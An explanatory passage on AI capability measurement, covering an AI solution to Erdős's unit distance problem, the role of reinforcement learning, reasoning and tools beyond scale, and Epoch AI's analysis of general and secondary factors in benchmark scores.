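Previously unsolved problems can test a system without dataset artifacts, because there are no labelled answers to guess. One example is the AI solution to Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which Mitchell discussed in her 2026 interview. The solution is strong evidence that recent systems have real mathematical ability, but it is not evidence about BERT or GPT-3. Success on one problem also does not show how reliably a system reads an ordinary sentence.

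Scale does not explain all of the progress either. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, whereas developers now also train their leading systems with reinforcement learning, let them reason at length and give them tools such as program execution. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes that developers are investing heavily in specialised training data. It offers two explanations for the common factor in benchmark scores, both of which would produce much the same scores. Improving one general ability may make a model better at everything, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once.

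Epoch AI found a second, much weaker factor, which is slight evidence for separate abilities. Claude models stood out for doing well on tasks that involve operating software, but less well on vision and advanced mathematics than their general level would suggest. If developers have to work on each ability separately, models can make real gains that don't extend to tasks they weren't trained for. Krakauer found that the general factor began to rise faster around mid-2024, about when developers introduced models that reason before answering. The timing suggests that the new methods contributed, but measuring how much would require comparing models of the same size trained with and without them.
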